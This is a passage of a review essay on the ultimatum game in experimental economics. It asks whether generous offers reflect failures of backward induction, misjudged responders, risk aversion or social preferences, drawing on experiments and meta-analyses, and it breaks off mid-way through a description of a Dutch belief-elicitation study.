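# Bounded rationality and fair offers in the ultimatum game: do proposers fail at backward induction?

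## What is the ultimatum game, and what does backward induction predict?

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists use to study how people divide money. One player, the proposer, suggests a split of a fixed sum, the "pie". The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share the proposer named; otherwise, both get nothing. The game then ends, with no counter-offers. Both players know the rules and the size of the pie before they start.

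In the notation of *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), the proposer divides a pie of size p into a share x for themselves and a share y for the responder, with x + y = p. The responder then accepts (δ = 1) or refuses (δ = 0), and the payoffs are δx and δy. Money is lost only if the responder refuses, so the players just have to settle the division.

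If both players want only money, game theory predicts that the proposer will offer almost nothing and the responder will accept. Real proposers mostly offer 40 to 50 per cent. One explanation is bounded rationality, which here means that players have limited ability to reason through the game or to learn from playing it. Whether that explanation works depends a good deal on what the prediction assumes.

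### Solving the game from its last move

Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, by working out what each later player will choose. In an ultimatum game over 10 indivisible coins, the responder moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer from 1 to 10 coins, because rejecting brings nothing. At an offer of 0, the responder gets nothing either way and could accept or reject.

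The proposer anticipates the responder's choice and makes the offer that earns the most. If the responder would reject 0, the best offer is 1, because offering 0 earns the proposer nothing, offering 1 earns 9, offering 2 earns 8, and so on. If the responder would accept 0, the best offer is 0 and the proposer keeps all 10 coins. Backward induction therefore gives two solutions, and in both the proposer makes the smallest offer that the responder will accept.

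### Why every split is still a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Suppose the responder accepts any offer of at least t and the proposer offers exactly t. If they are dividing 10 and t = 5, each earns 5. The proposer would earn 4 by offering 6 and nothing by offering 4. The responder would still earn 5 after lowering t to 3 and would earn nothing after raising it to 6. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

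The same argument holds for every t from 0 to 10. (At t = 10 the proposer earns nothing whatever they offer, so no other offer is better.) Zamir (2000) states the general result in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* that, for a stake of any size, every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. An equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome even when both players are perfectly selfish.

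This is possible because the responder loses nothing by planning to refuse offers of 1 to 4 if the proposer never makes one. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium to remain one in every later part of the game. In the ultimatum game, each possible offer starts a later part in which only the responder moves. After an offer of 2, a responder with a threshold of 5 would have to turn down 2 coins and get none. A money-maximiser would not do that, so the threat is empty and the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Every threshold from 2 upwards fails in the same way, because some positive offer lies below it. Only thresholds of 0 and 1 remain, and they give the same two solutions as backward induction.

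Güth and Kocher also derive the minimum offer by comparing the responder's acceptance thresholds. A responder with a threshold of 1 earns at least as much as one with a threshold of 5 whatever the offer, and strictly more if the offer is 1 to 4. A money-maximising responder can therefore rule out the higher threshold, and a proposer who expects this offers the minimum.

Zamir thinks it is misleading to call the minimal offer "the" prediction of game theory, because subgame perfection is only one of several solution concepts. Güth and Kocher think responders' rejections of low offers are a bigger problem for game theory than the popularity of equal offers.

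### What the prediction takes for granted

Falk, in *Bargaining experiments*, sets out the assumptions behind backward-induction predictions for a two-round game, where the responder may make a counter-offer. Both players know the rules, look ahead and care only about money, each knows this about the other, and the first player knows that the second knows it. The ultimatum game requires weaker assumptions because it ends after the responder's answer. Cooper and Kagel (2009) point out in *Other Regarding Preferences* that the responder doesn't need backward induction and has no uncertainty about what the other player will do. The responder has already seen the offer and chooses between two sums of money.

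Only the proposer has to reason, and the prediction assumes that they are selfish, can think one step ahead, and believe that the responder is selfish and rational too.

A proposer who lacks any one of these can depart from the minimal offer, and the offer alone will not show which one is missing. Someone who cares about the responder's payoff may reason flawlessly and still offer 5. Someone who never thinks about the responder's choice may offer 5 out of habit, which is the case the bounded-rationality explanation describes. Someone who is selfish and reasons well may doubt that the responder will accept 1. If this last proposer thinks an offer of 1 has a 30 per cent chance of success and an offer of 4 a 90 per cent chance, the expected earnings are 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so 4 is the better offer.

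Zamir describes the opposite case. After a session in Jerusalem, a student who had earned nothing came up, visibly upset, and said the other players were stupid because they turned down positive amounts of money. The student understood backward induction but was wrong about how the other players would respond.

Rational players need not be selfish. In his part of *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), Eric van Damme argues that nothing in the axioms of utility theory requires selfishness. To keep the problem simple, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that players want money. Backward induction works just as well for players with social preferences, which depend on other people's payoffs or intentions as well as their own payoff. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Cooper and Kagel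 describe, a player can lose utility from having less than the other. Say the responder loses one unit for each coin by which they fall behind. An offer of 3 is then worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1, which is worse than the 0 from refusing. An offer of 4 is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. This responder refuses 3 and accepts 4, so a selfish proposer who reasons backwards offers 4.

### The first experiment

In September 1977 Werner Güth, a newly appointed professor at Cologne, left a workshop with 1,000 German marks to run experiments. Güth and Kocher recall that bargaining experiments of the time usually let people talk face to face, so physical attraction, old acquaintance and many other things could influence the bargaining. Güth wanted the simplest strategic bargaining problem he could find, without those influences. The result was Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum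 bargaining*.

Twenty-one pairs divided pies of 4 to 10 marks. Falk reports a mean offer of 37 per cent of the pie, with 7 of the 21 proposers offering an equal split, the most common choice. Bahr (2009), in *Sustainability*, reports a mean of 35 per cent and says that about a tenth of the responders refused. In one refused split the proposer had proposed to keep everything, and in another 80 per cent. Only the second refusal cost the responder any money.

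When the subjects played again a week later, the mean offer fell to 32 per cent, only 2 of 21 proposers split equally, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Proposers had moved towards the minimal offer but were still far above it, and responders refused more offers than in the first round. Two rounds with 21 pairs can't establish a trend. Bahr also doubts that the subjects were anonymous to one another, because they came from a seminar, and people who expect to see each other again have reasons to be generous that the theory leaves out. Güth and colleagues concluded that "subjects often rely on what they consider a fair or justified result".

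The same paper contains a second, harder game. The proposer sorts 5 black and 9 white chips into two piles, the responder picks one pile, and the proposer gets the other. Every chip is worth 2 to the proposer, while black chips are worth 2 and white chips 1 to the responder. Backward induction predicts that the proposer will sort the chips by colour. The responder will then take the black pile, which is worth 10 to them rather than 9, and leave the proposer with the white pile, worth 18. Van Damme notes that the selfish prediction does much better here than in the ultimatum game, even though the chip game requires more calculation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that weak reasoning explains the prediction's failure in the simple game. Van Damme suggests that the unfairness of the ultimatum game is obvious at once, whereas people have to work it out in the chip game. The split is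 also much milder, at 18 to 10 rather than 9 to 1, which may matter too.

### What later experiments found

Thousands of ultimatum experiments and variations have followed, and the main pattern has held up. Falk pools 875 offers from nine sets of games in several countries. About 71 per cent of the offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the pie, and about 4 per cent were below 20 per cent (25 per cent in the Slovak games).

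*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), the standard meta-analysis, statistically pools 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the pie on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. The rejection rate is low mainly because most offers are high. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, while acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent.

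More recent pooled estimates of the average offer are close to earlier ones. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* reports a weighted mean offer of 42.3 per cent across 97 observations from 42 articles published between 1983 and 2012. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates 42.58 per cent from 96 observations in 29 countries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40.88 to 44.28. It excluded games with fixed partners, games for pretend money or very small sums, and games in which the experimenter told players the subgame-perfect solution before they chose, so these design features do not explain the generous average.

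Oosterbeek and colleagues found larger offers among inexperienced subjects, and the regressions in *Social preferences across different populations* imply that offers are about 3 or 4 percentage points lower in repeated ultimatum games than in single ones. Both results are in the direction we would expect if proposers learn to offer less with experience. But they compare different studies with different subjects, and a drop of 3 or 4 points would leave almost all of the gap between observed offers and the backward induction prediction.

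Larger sums don't close the gap either. Cooper and Kagel report an experiment by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth in the Slovak Republic, where the largest pie equalled three months' average wages. The mean offer was 45 per cent with the smallest pie and 43 per cent with the largest. Responders' rejection rate for offers below half did fall, from 26 to 14 per cent.

Culture makes more of a difference, at least outside industrial societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the mean offer was 26 per cent and responders refused only 1 offer in 21, so low offers carried little risk. Eyal Winter, writing in the collection by van Damme and colleagues, reports that the Machiguenga saw their role and the amount they received as a matter of luck.

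### Two procedures that later experiments rely on

In the plain game, an experimenter sees each responder's answer to only one offer. Few proposers make low offers, so there is little data on who would refuse them. The strategy method avoids this problem by having responders state the smallest offer they would accept before they see the actual one. This threshold is the t in the equilibrium argument above, which should be 0 or 1 coin for a selfish responder. The method assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept a larger one. Most responders fit this assumption, though Güth and Kocher note a few who reject offers of more than half. In another version, each subject decides for both roles before a random draw assigns one.

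The procedure may affect behaviour. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under the strategy method offers were higher and responders were less willing to accept, while *Social preferences across different populations* shows no significant effect on offers. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Sally Blount in which subjects first stated thresholds without knowing which role they would get. Somewhat under 35 per cent would accept a dollar or less. When subjects knew they would be responders and saw the distribution of possible offers, more than 60 per cent would. Thresholds from different designs are therefore hard to compare.

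Behaviour in many laboratory games changes with practice. In the one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, van Damme and colleagues report that about half of newcomers defect, but more than 90 per cent do so after ten games against new opponents. To see whether practice matters in the ultimatum game, people have to play it repeatedly. But if the same two people keep meeting, a selfish responder has a reason to refuse a low offer, which is to get a better one later. Randomly re-matching the players each round largely removes that reason. Cooper and Kagel describe the typical design as ten games with different partners and fixed roles, after which the experimenter pays out on one game picked at random.

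When ten proposers and ten responders are randomly paired in each of ten rounds, a given proposer will almost certainly meet some responder more than once, though usually neither will know it. Absolute stranger matching prevents any pair from meeting twice, but it requires at least as many responders as rounds.

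## What does the bounded-rationality explanation claim?

Some people who explain fair offers by bounded rationality blame the proposer's reasoning, others the proposer's beliefs, and others slow learning by proposers or responders. These explanations lead to different predictions for games in which a computer replaces the responder, or players get training or play many rounds.

### Four claims under one name

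The most literal claim is that proposers divide the sum without thinking ahead to how the responder will react to the offer. Only this claim describes a failure of backward induction.

Another version of the explanation is that proposers think ahead but misjudge what responders will accept. Suppose the proposer is dividing 10, and responders accept every offer of 5 and 90 per cent of offers of 3. Offering 3 then earns 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 on average, against 5 for the equal split. A proposer who believes that only 40 per cent of responders accept 3 expects to earn 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 by offering it, and so offers 5. This proposer reasons correctly from a mistaken belief and earns 1.3 less per game on average.

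Proposers may also adapt by trial and error and never find the offer that pays best. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning, a player repeats a choice more often the more it has earned, without considering how the responder thinks. Someone who offers 5 and always earns 5 has little reason to try anything else, and never finds out how responders would have answered an offer of 2. Brenner and Vriend (2006) defend a claim of this kind in *On the Behavior of Proposers in Ultimatum Games*.

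The remaining claim is about responders, who may not yet have learned that rejecting costs them money. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, argue that the payoffs make responders "noisier" (more prone to error) than proposers. Rejecting 1 coin out of 10 costs the responder 1 coin and the proposer 9, so the proposer has far more reason to adapt. Proposers may then raise their offers before responders learn to accept low ones, which would not be a mistake on the proposers' part. After that, responders would rarely see a low offer to learn from.

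The table shows what each claim predicts, with social preferences for comparison. It assumes that the computer accepts any positive offer and that the proposer knows this. Training means a lesson in backward induction or, for responders, in what a rejection costs.

| Claim | First offers | Offers to a computer | After training | With experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers do not look ahead | Depend on the rule they use instead | Same as to people | Fall to the lowest offer they expect responders to accept | No prediction without a theory of learning |
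| Proposers misjudge responders | Too high or too low, depending on the error | Minimal at once | Little change, unless they also learn the true acceptance rates | Move towards the best reply |
| Proposers go by trial and error | Depend on where they start | Start as with people, then drift down | Little change | Move slowly towards the best reply, and may stall |
| Responders have not learned | High if proposers expect rejections | Minimal | Responders accept less, then offers fall | Responders accept less, then offers fall, perhaps very late |
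| Social preferences | Often near half | Minimal at once | Little change | Stable, apart from learning what others accept |

None of the four claims about bounded rationality predicts an equal split in the first game without a further assumption. Low offers to a computer don't distinguish between the explanations, because they fit social preferences, misjudged beliefs and inexperienced responders equally well. High offers to a computer are more informative, because people who care about fairness have no reason to make them. Teaching proposers backward induction should lower their offers to people mainly if they had not been looking ahead, though they may also take the lesson as a sign that the experimenter wants low offers.

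Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, point to trouble in handling probabilities and dislike of risk as two further reasons for high offers. Only the first is a limit on reasoning, since dislike of risk is a preference. A selfish proposer who knows that offering 3 earns 6.3 on average may still prefer a certain 5.

### Why failing to look ahead does not produce an equal split

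If a proposer wants money and gives no thought to the responder, the obvious choice is to keep all 10 coins. This offer of 0 is no higher than the one backward induction predicts, so a lack of foresight alone makes the observed offers harder to explain.

This proposer needs some other reason to choose 5. It could be a habit carried over from everyday sharing, a focal point (a solution people settle on because it stands out, as half does), or a norm. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, asked 177 people online which offer was morally right, and 92 per cent said half. Any of these reasons would explain the 5, whereas the lack of foresight explains only why the proposer doesn't go on to consider 3 or 4.

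A proposer may offer 5 out of habit or out of a preference for fairness. Working through the responder's choice should weaken the habit, but a proposer who values fairness should still offer 5.

Experimenters use the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse what the first gives, to check whether proposers consider the responder's answer at all. A proposer who ignores the answer should give the same amount in both games. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter, writing in the collection by van Damme and colleagues, describe an experiment by Bill Harbaugh and others with 310 children and teenagers aged 7 to 18. Even the youngest gave much less as dictators than they offered as proposers, so they were taking the risk of refusal into account.

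The youngest children in Harbaugh's study also made the lowest average offers in the ultimatum game. This is a problem for the view that generous offers come from weak reasoning, since we would expect the youngest to reason least well. An earlier study by Murnighan and Saxon found that younger children offered more. Kocher and Sutter think the results probably differ because Murnighan and Saxon used hypothetical rewards, while Harbaugh's subjects played for real ones.

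It is hard to tell from adults' offers alone whether proposers lack foresight or doubt the responder. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) applies a model of limited reasoning to ultimatum offers from an earlier experiment. Perfectly rational proposers would all make the single best request, but actual requests vary. The paper gives two possible reasons, uncertainty about the responder's abilities and limits on the proposer's own reasoning, and the offers fit either.

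### The rival explanation: social preferences

Van Damme separates what people want from how well they pursue it, and recalls that experimenters after 1982 at first assumed players were selfish and asked whether they used backward induction. The experimenters asked only later what players wanted, the question that theories of social preferences try to answer.

The simplest such theory is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. A proposer who dislikes being ahead may offer 5 for that reason alone. But it is enough for the responder to dislike being behind, as in the Fehr and Schmidt example above.

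Reciprocity, the wish to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm, also takes intentions into account. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger work out its consequences for the ultimatum game in the same collection. In their theory the responder's utility is

money + Y × (responder's kindness to the proposer) × (proposer's kindness to the responder),

where Y measures how much reciprocity matters to the responder. Both kindness terms can be negative. Two negatives multiply to a positive, so hurting someone unkind is worth something.

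Suppose the pie is 10 coins and Y = 0.1. The proposer's kindness is the amount they intend the responder to get minus 5, the midpoint between the most and the least they could give. Rejecting an offer of x deprives the proposer of 10 − x coins, so the responder's kindness is −(10 − x) if they reject and 0 if they accept.

- Offer of 2, which the proposer expects the responder to accept: rejecting is worth 0.1 × (−8) × (−3) = 2.4, more than the 2 coins, so the responder rejects.
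- Offer of 4, with the same expectation: rejecting is worth 0.1 × (−6) × (−1) = 0.6, so the responder accepts.
- Offer of 3, with the same expectation: rejecting is worth 0.1 × (−7) × (−2) = 1.4, so the responder accepts.
- Offer of 3, which the proposer expects the responder to reject: the proposer meant the responder to get nothing, so the proposer's kindness is −5. Rejecting is worth 0.1 × (−7) × (−5) = 3.5, and the responder rejects.

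A responder may therefore accept or reject the same 3 coins, depending on what they think the proposer intended. Judging those intentions takes more reasoning than backward induction with selfish players. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also predict that responders will accept lower offers from a computer, because a computer is neither kind nor unkind.

Some refusals may not come from a sense of fairness. Capraro cites an experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues in which some subjects rejected low ultimatum offers but gave nothing in the dictator game. Capraro attributes such refusals to spite, a desire to be better off than the other player even at one's own cost. Another possible explanation is that these subjects disliked having less than the other player but didn't mind having more.

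### Güth and Kliemt: give up maximisation

Both explanations so far treat the perfectly rational player as the reference point. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, want to drop that reference point. They argue that when results didn't fit the theory, economists added new motives to the utility function and kept assuming that people maximise it. Without separate evidence that people are averse to inequality, they say, explaining equal splits by inequality aversion is like saying that opium makes you sleepy because it has a "dormitory power", which means only that it makes you sleepy. They want utility maximisation "eliminated from economics without further ado", even before anyone has a replacement.

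Their own starting point is Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing. A person who satisfices looks for a result that meets an aspiration level and does not search for the best one. Güth and Kliemt imagine a proposer working through four questions:

1. What do I want? A large share, but the responder has to accept.
2. Where do these conflict? Offering less than half may upset the responder. Half is safe, and it suits my self-esteem.
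3. If I ask for more, where will the responder draw the line? There is no definite answer, but a third of the pie is the likeliest threshold.
4. What should I do? Offer half, or take the risk and offer a third.

A proposer who thinks the sum is too small to be worth more effort may stop after question 2 and offer half. This explains why the proposer chooses half, which a lack of foresight alone does not. But the imagined proposer thinks about the responder from the first question on, so they do look ahead, and are limited by how much effort they are willing to make.

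Güth and Kliemt admit that they can offer little support for this sequence beyond its plausibility, and that the reasoning could go differently. Their complaint about inequality aversion also applies to their own account, because an aspiration to half explains nothing if the only evidence for it is an offer of half. To get independent evidence, they propose having players think aloud or recording the discussions of teams that play as a single player.

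Reinhard Selten and Rosemarie Nagel, in the collection by van Damme and colleagues, describe a theory of this type that makes predictions beyond the ordinary game. In an experiment by Mitzkewitz and Nagel, the proposer knew the size of the pie, while the responder knew only that it was equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, an average of 3.5. In the theory, the proposer guesses that the responder will want about half the average, and so offers 1.5 or 2. If this would leave the proposer with less than half the actual pie, the proposer offers half instead. A proposer with a pie of 6 thus offers 25 or 33 per cent, and one with a pie of 2 offers half.

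This fitted the data better than equal splitting did, and after some learning only about 20 per cent of proposals were equal splits. Selten and Nagel conclude that social preferences are a questionable explanation for such results. The experiment suggests that many proposers offer what they think will satisfy the responder, although a selfish proposer who reasons well would do the same.

Güth scorns patching utility functions, which he calls the "neoclassical repair shop". Van Damme does not, and prefers to improve the existing models step by step.

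### Capraro's statement of the dispute

Capraro's review, citing Brenner and Vriend, describes the bounded-rationality explanation as the claim that proposers fail to use backward induction. Capraro briefly argues that bounded rationality is "likely to play very little role in determining proposers' decisions", citing two papers. *Learning (not) to yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2013, cited in a 2010 version) reports an experiment with random re-matching in which proposers quickly came to offer an equal share and responders to demand one. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pools data from repeated games and finds that responders accept low offers less often as they gain experience, which Capraro takes as a sign that players seem to be learning a norm. The argument is that practice should remove mistakes, so behaviour that persists or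 grows stricter with practice is probably not a mistake.

Capraro's own experiment supports the explanation based on social preferences. Subjects played the ultimatum game and also chose how to pay three people, either 13 cents each or 15, 23 and 13 cents. Some subjects saw the equal payment labelled as the nice choice, and others saw the unequal payment labelled that way. This let Capraro separate people who want equality from people who want to do whatever seems right. Inequity aversion, and to a lesser extent self-interest, best explained high offers. Most people had said that offering half was right, but the wish to do right had no causal effect on offers. The experiment measured people's preferences and not their reasoning, so some proposers may still have failed to look ahead.

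Both the attribution and the rejection need checking against the papers that Capraro cites. Brenner and Vriend write in their abstract that proposers do not learn to make the offer that pays best, and that the task itself makes this unsurprising. This is the trial-and-error claim, which could be true even if every proposer were capable of backward induction.

The evidence against the bounded-rationality explanation is also less direct than it seems. If responders demand half, a selfish proposer does best by offering half, and should learn to do so by trial and error. Convergence to equal splits therefore cannot show by itself that proposers care about fairness, or that they reasoned well when they made their first offers. Cooper and Dutcher studied responders, so their results mainly test the claim that responders have yet to learn what a rejection costs.

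## Are fair offers a mistake, given how responders behave?

Whether a fair offer is a mistake depends on what a lower offer would have earned. Real responders refuse many low offers. A proposer who predicts this correctly and picks the offer with the highest average earnings is making a best reply to the responders they face.

### What pays best against real responders

In an invented example with a pie of 10, responders accept an offer of 2 with probability 0.3, 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.85, and they always accept 5. The proposer's average earnings are the chance of acceptance times the amount they keep.

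| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Average earnings | Acceptance rate needed to match an equal split | Average square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.60 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.85 | 5.1 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | – | 2.24 |

Offering 4 earns the proposer the most. The minimal offer of 1 can't earn more than 2.7, because responders are unlikely to accept it more often than they accept 2. An entirely selfish proposer who does backward induction correctly can therefore make a near-equal offer.

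Offering 4 earns more on average than an equal split only if responders accept it more than five times in six, so a proposer who puts the acceptance rate at 0.8 instead of 0.85 should offer 5. Offering 5 instead of 4 loses only 0.1 on average, while offering 3 loses 0.9, so a proposer unsure which offers responders will accept has good reason to offer more.

Dislike of risk also favors higher offers. In the last column of the table, the proposer's utility is the square root of the money they get, so each extra coin is worth less than the one before. This proposer prefers the certain 5 (utility 2.24) to the gamble on 6 (expected utility 2.08). They therefore offer half, even though they have no interest in fairness, know the acceptance rates exactly and make no error of reasoning.

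Some evidence suggests that this kind of caution matters. Qi and colleagues told 425 students the exact probability that a computer would accept each possible offer from a pie of 200. It accepted 50 with probability 0.44 and 100 with probability 0.55, so offering 50 earned 66 on average and offering 100 earned 55. With square-root utility, the equal split is slightly better (0.55 × √100 = 5.50, against 0.44 × √150 = 5.39). Students who were strongly risk averse in a separate lottery test, grouped with a few whose lottery choices followed no clear pattern, offered 79 on average, and the others offered 67. Risk aversion seems to account for part of the excess, but even the less cautious students offered well over 50.

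### Do the commonest offers earn the most?

In 1991, Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir worked out the best reply from real responses in the same way, for ultimatum games over 1,000 points in the United States, Yugoslavia, Israel and Japan. As Zamir describes the calculation, they pooled all the responses in a country, found how often responders refused each offer, and computed what each offer earned on average. American proposers, for example, offered 300 points 15 times, and responders accepted 4 times. The offer earned proposers about 187 points on average, far less than an equal split did.

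CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a section of an economics textbook, makes the same calculation for Kenyan farmers and American students, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Among the farmers, 96 per cent of responders would accept 40 per cent of the pie, but only 52 per cent would accept 30 per cent. Offering 40 per cent would therefore earn the proposer 58 per cent of the pie on average, while offering 30 per cent would earn 36 per cent. The students were more willing to accept low offers.

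| Proposers | Commonest offer (% of pie) | Offer that earned most (% of pie) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1991, round 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Yugoslavia, 1991, round 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Israel, 1991, round 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Japan, 1991, round 10 | 40 and 45 | 45 |
| Kenyan farmers | 40 | 40 |
| American students | 30 | 30 |

Roth and his co-authors concluded that by the last round proposers were adapting in a way "roughly consistent with simple income-maximization". Zamir is tempted to go further and say the players had reached a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one. He concedes that this is speculation, since refusing money in a one-shot game is not rational for someone who wants only money.

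This bears on an older argument about whether game theory gives useful advice. Richard Thaler wrote in 1988 that it does not, because in bargaining experiments by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, the players who came closest to the theory's strategies did not earn the most. Zamir finds this self-contradictory, because if the subgame-perfect strategy earned less, perhaps it was rational not to play it.

The match in the table is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. In the United States and Yugoslavia the most profitable offer was also the equal one, so a fair-minded proposer and a greedy one would have made the same offer. The Israeli result is more informative, because the most profitable offer there was below half and proposers made that offer. But the 1991 figures come from the tenth round, so proposers may have learned what to offer by trial and error, without predicting how responders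 would behave. CORE Econ cautions that the farmers who made offers came from the same population as those who responded, so they may well have shared the responders' dislike of inequality and offered 40 per cent for that reason.

Offers also varied a good deal around the most common one. About a fifth of the American students offered nothing at all, and no responder in either group was willing to accept nothing. Around half of the students offered less than the 30 per cent that paid best. Among the farmers, about 40 per cent of proposers offered 30 per cent of the pie or less, and offers of 20 per cent had only a one-in-ten chance of being accepted. These proposers, who offered too little, are the clearest cases in the data of misjudging or ignoring the responder.

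The students could be some way from the most profitable offer without losing much, though, because most offers earned nearly the same on average. Given the acceptance rates in the textbook, offering 10 per cent earned a proposer an average of 54 per cent of the pie, offering 30 per cent earned 59.5, offering 40 per cent earned 54 and an equal split earned 50.

Other studies found that proposers offer more than the amount that would earn them the most. *Using Experimental Data to Model Bargaining Behavior in Ultimatum Games* (Sunder and Lin, 2003) models proposers who take the probability of rejection into account and compares the model with data from earlier experiments. According to Capraro, an earlier version from 2002 found that 60 per cent of proposers offered more than the most profitable amount. Capraro also cites a 2001 study by Henrich and colleagues, which found that the most common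 offer was substantially above the most profitable one in most of the 15 small-scale societies it covered. Colin Camerer, reviewing the field in 2003, concluded that some of the generosity in ultimatum games "is altruistic rather than strategic".

Altruism is a reasonable explanation for offers above the best reply, but not the only one. The best-reply calculation assumes a proposer who is indifferent to risk, and we have seen that a cautious one offers more. It also requires an estimate of how responders would treat low offers, which is hard to make where such offers are rare. Among the Machiguenga, for example, responders accepted almost every low offer, and proposers earned about 70 per cent of the pie on average. An offer of 10 per cent would have earned them more if responders accepted it more than 78 per cent of the time. Responders may well have done so, but a proposer who had never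 seen such an offer could not be sure.

### Generosity or fear of rejection?

The dictator game separates fairness from fear of rejection more cleanly, because the second player can't refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994) used it to test the "fairness hypothesis" that proposers make generous offers only because they want to be fair. If that were true, people would give as much in the dictator game as they offer in the ultimatum game. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that Forsythe and colleagues found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game, so fairness alone does not explain the generous offers.

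A hypothetical population shows how the motives combine. Suppose 4 in 10 people want an equal split, the other 6 are selfish, and responders behave as in the first table. As dictators, the fair-minded give 5 and the selfish give nothing, for an average of 2. As proposers, the fair-minded still offer 5, but the selfish offer 4, so the average rises to 4.4. Fear of rejection accounts for more than half of that average, although 4 in 10 proposers would have offered 5 anyway.

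Most of the dictator experiments come from rich countries. *Social preferences across different populations* compares its ultimatum results with 144 dictator results and finds that the gap between the two games becomes harder to detect as countries get poorer. It explains this with two earlier findings, that people in less market-oriented societies offer less in the ultimatum game and that dictators in less developed countries give more. This is weaker evidence for pure fairness than it may look, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

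The analysis also treats the average ultimatum offer as a measure of the local fairness norm, reasoning that a risk-neutral proposer who knows responders' acceptance thresholds will offer the average threshold. Such a proposer will not always do so. In the first table, 30 per cent of responders have a threshold of 2, 30 per cent of 3, 25 per cent of 4 and 15 per cent of 5. The average is 3.25, but the most profitable offer is 4. A selfish proposer adds a safety margin to the average threshold, and the size of the margin depends on how much responders' thresholds vary.

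Zamir also attributes some of the generosity in the ultimatum game to fear of rejection, as part of a wider argument that self-interest is "alive and well" in such bargaining.

An experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) suggests that appearances matter as well. The players divided 100 points, which could be worth more money to one player than to the other, and the responder did not always know what a point was worth to the proposer. A 50–50 split of the points could therefore look fair but give the players very unequal amounts of money. Proposers offered less when they thought the responder would still accept. People who wanted the responder to have a fair share of the money would not have taken advantage of the responder's ignorance.

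Competition also changes offers. In one part of the 1991 four-country study, nine proposers competed for a single responder. In every session in all four countries, the responder took everything, which is the subgame-perfect outcome. CORE Econ describes an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr in which one proposer faced two responders. The average accepted offer was 26 per cent of the pie, compared with 43 per cent when there was only one responder. With two responders, one who refuses can't be sure of punishing the proposer, since the other may accept, and proposers seem to have understood that they could offer less.

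Eyal Winter and Zamir tested the best-reply idea more directly by mixing computer programs in with human players. In one design, six humans and four programs played in each role. The programs played only against humans, so four of the six human proposers faced a program in every round. The "tough" responder programs drew an acceptance threshold at random between 23 and 26 points out of 100 and accepted anything above it. The "fair" ones drew it between 46 and 49. Subjects played 50 or 70 rounds, and in most sessions they didn't know that some of their partners were programs.

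With the tough programs, the mean human offer fell from 47 points in the first ten rounds to 32 in the last ten. In a session with 20 human players and even tougher programs, whose thresholds lay between 13 and 16, it fell from 40 to 29. The mean offer rose from 47 to 49 in a session with fair programs, and stayed at 42 or 43 in a 20-player session without any programs. Roles were fixed, so the human proposers never received an offer from a program and could learn only from which of their own offers had succeeded. Telling subjects that they might meet a program made no significant difference.

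A fixed taste for equal splits can't explain these shifts. We would expect them from proposers who want money and revise their view of what responders accept. But the proposers had to learn the thresholds by playing, and they were still offering 40 points or more in the first ten rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether their opening offers were based on an accurate forecast.

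### Do proposers judge responders correctly?

A proposer needs accurate beliefs about responders to choose a best reply, but offers alone don't reveal those beliefs. Many experimenters assume that proposers know the true rejection rates, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Experimenters can instead ask proposers what they believe.

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had 377 proposers from a representative Dutch internet panel divide 10 euros by choosing one of eight splits. An equal split was not available, and the nearest offers were 4.50 and 5.50 euros. The proposers then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, or in some cases how many would reject it. The true acceptance rates came from 335 responders, who stated whether they would accept each of the eight offers.

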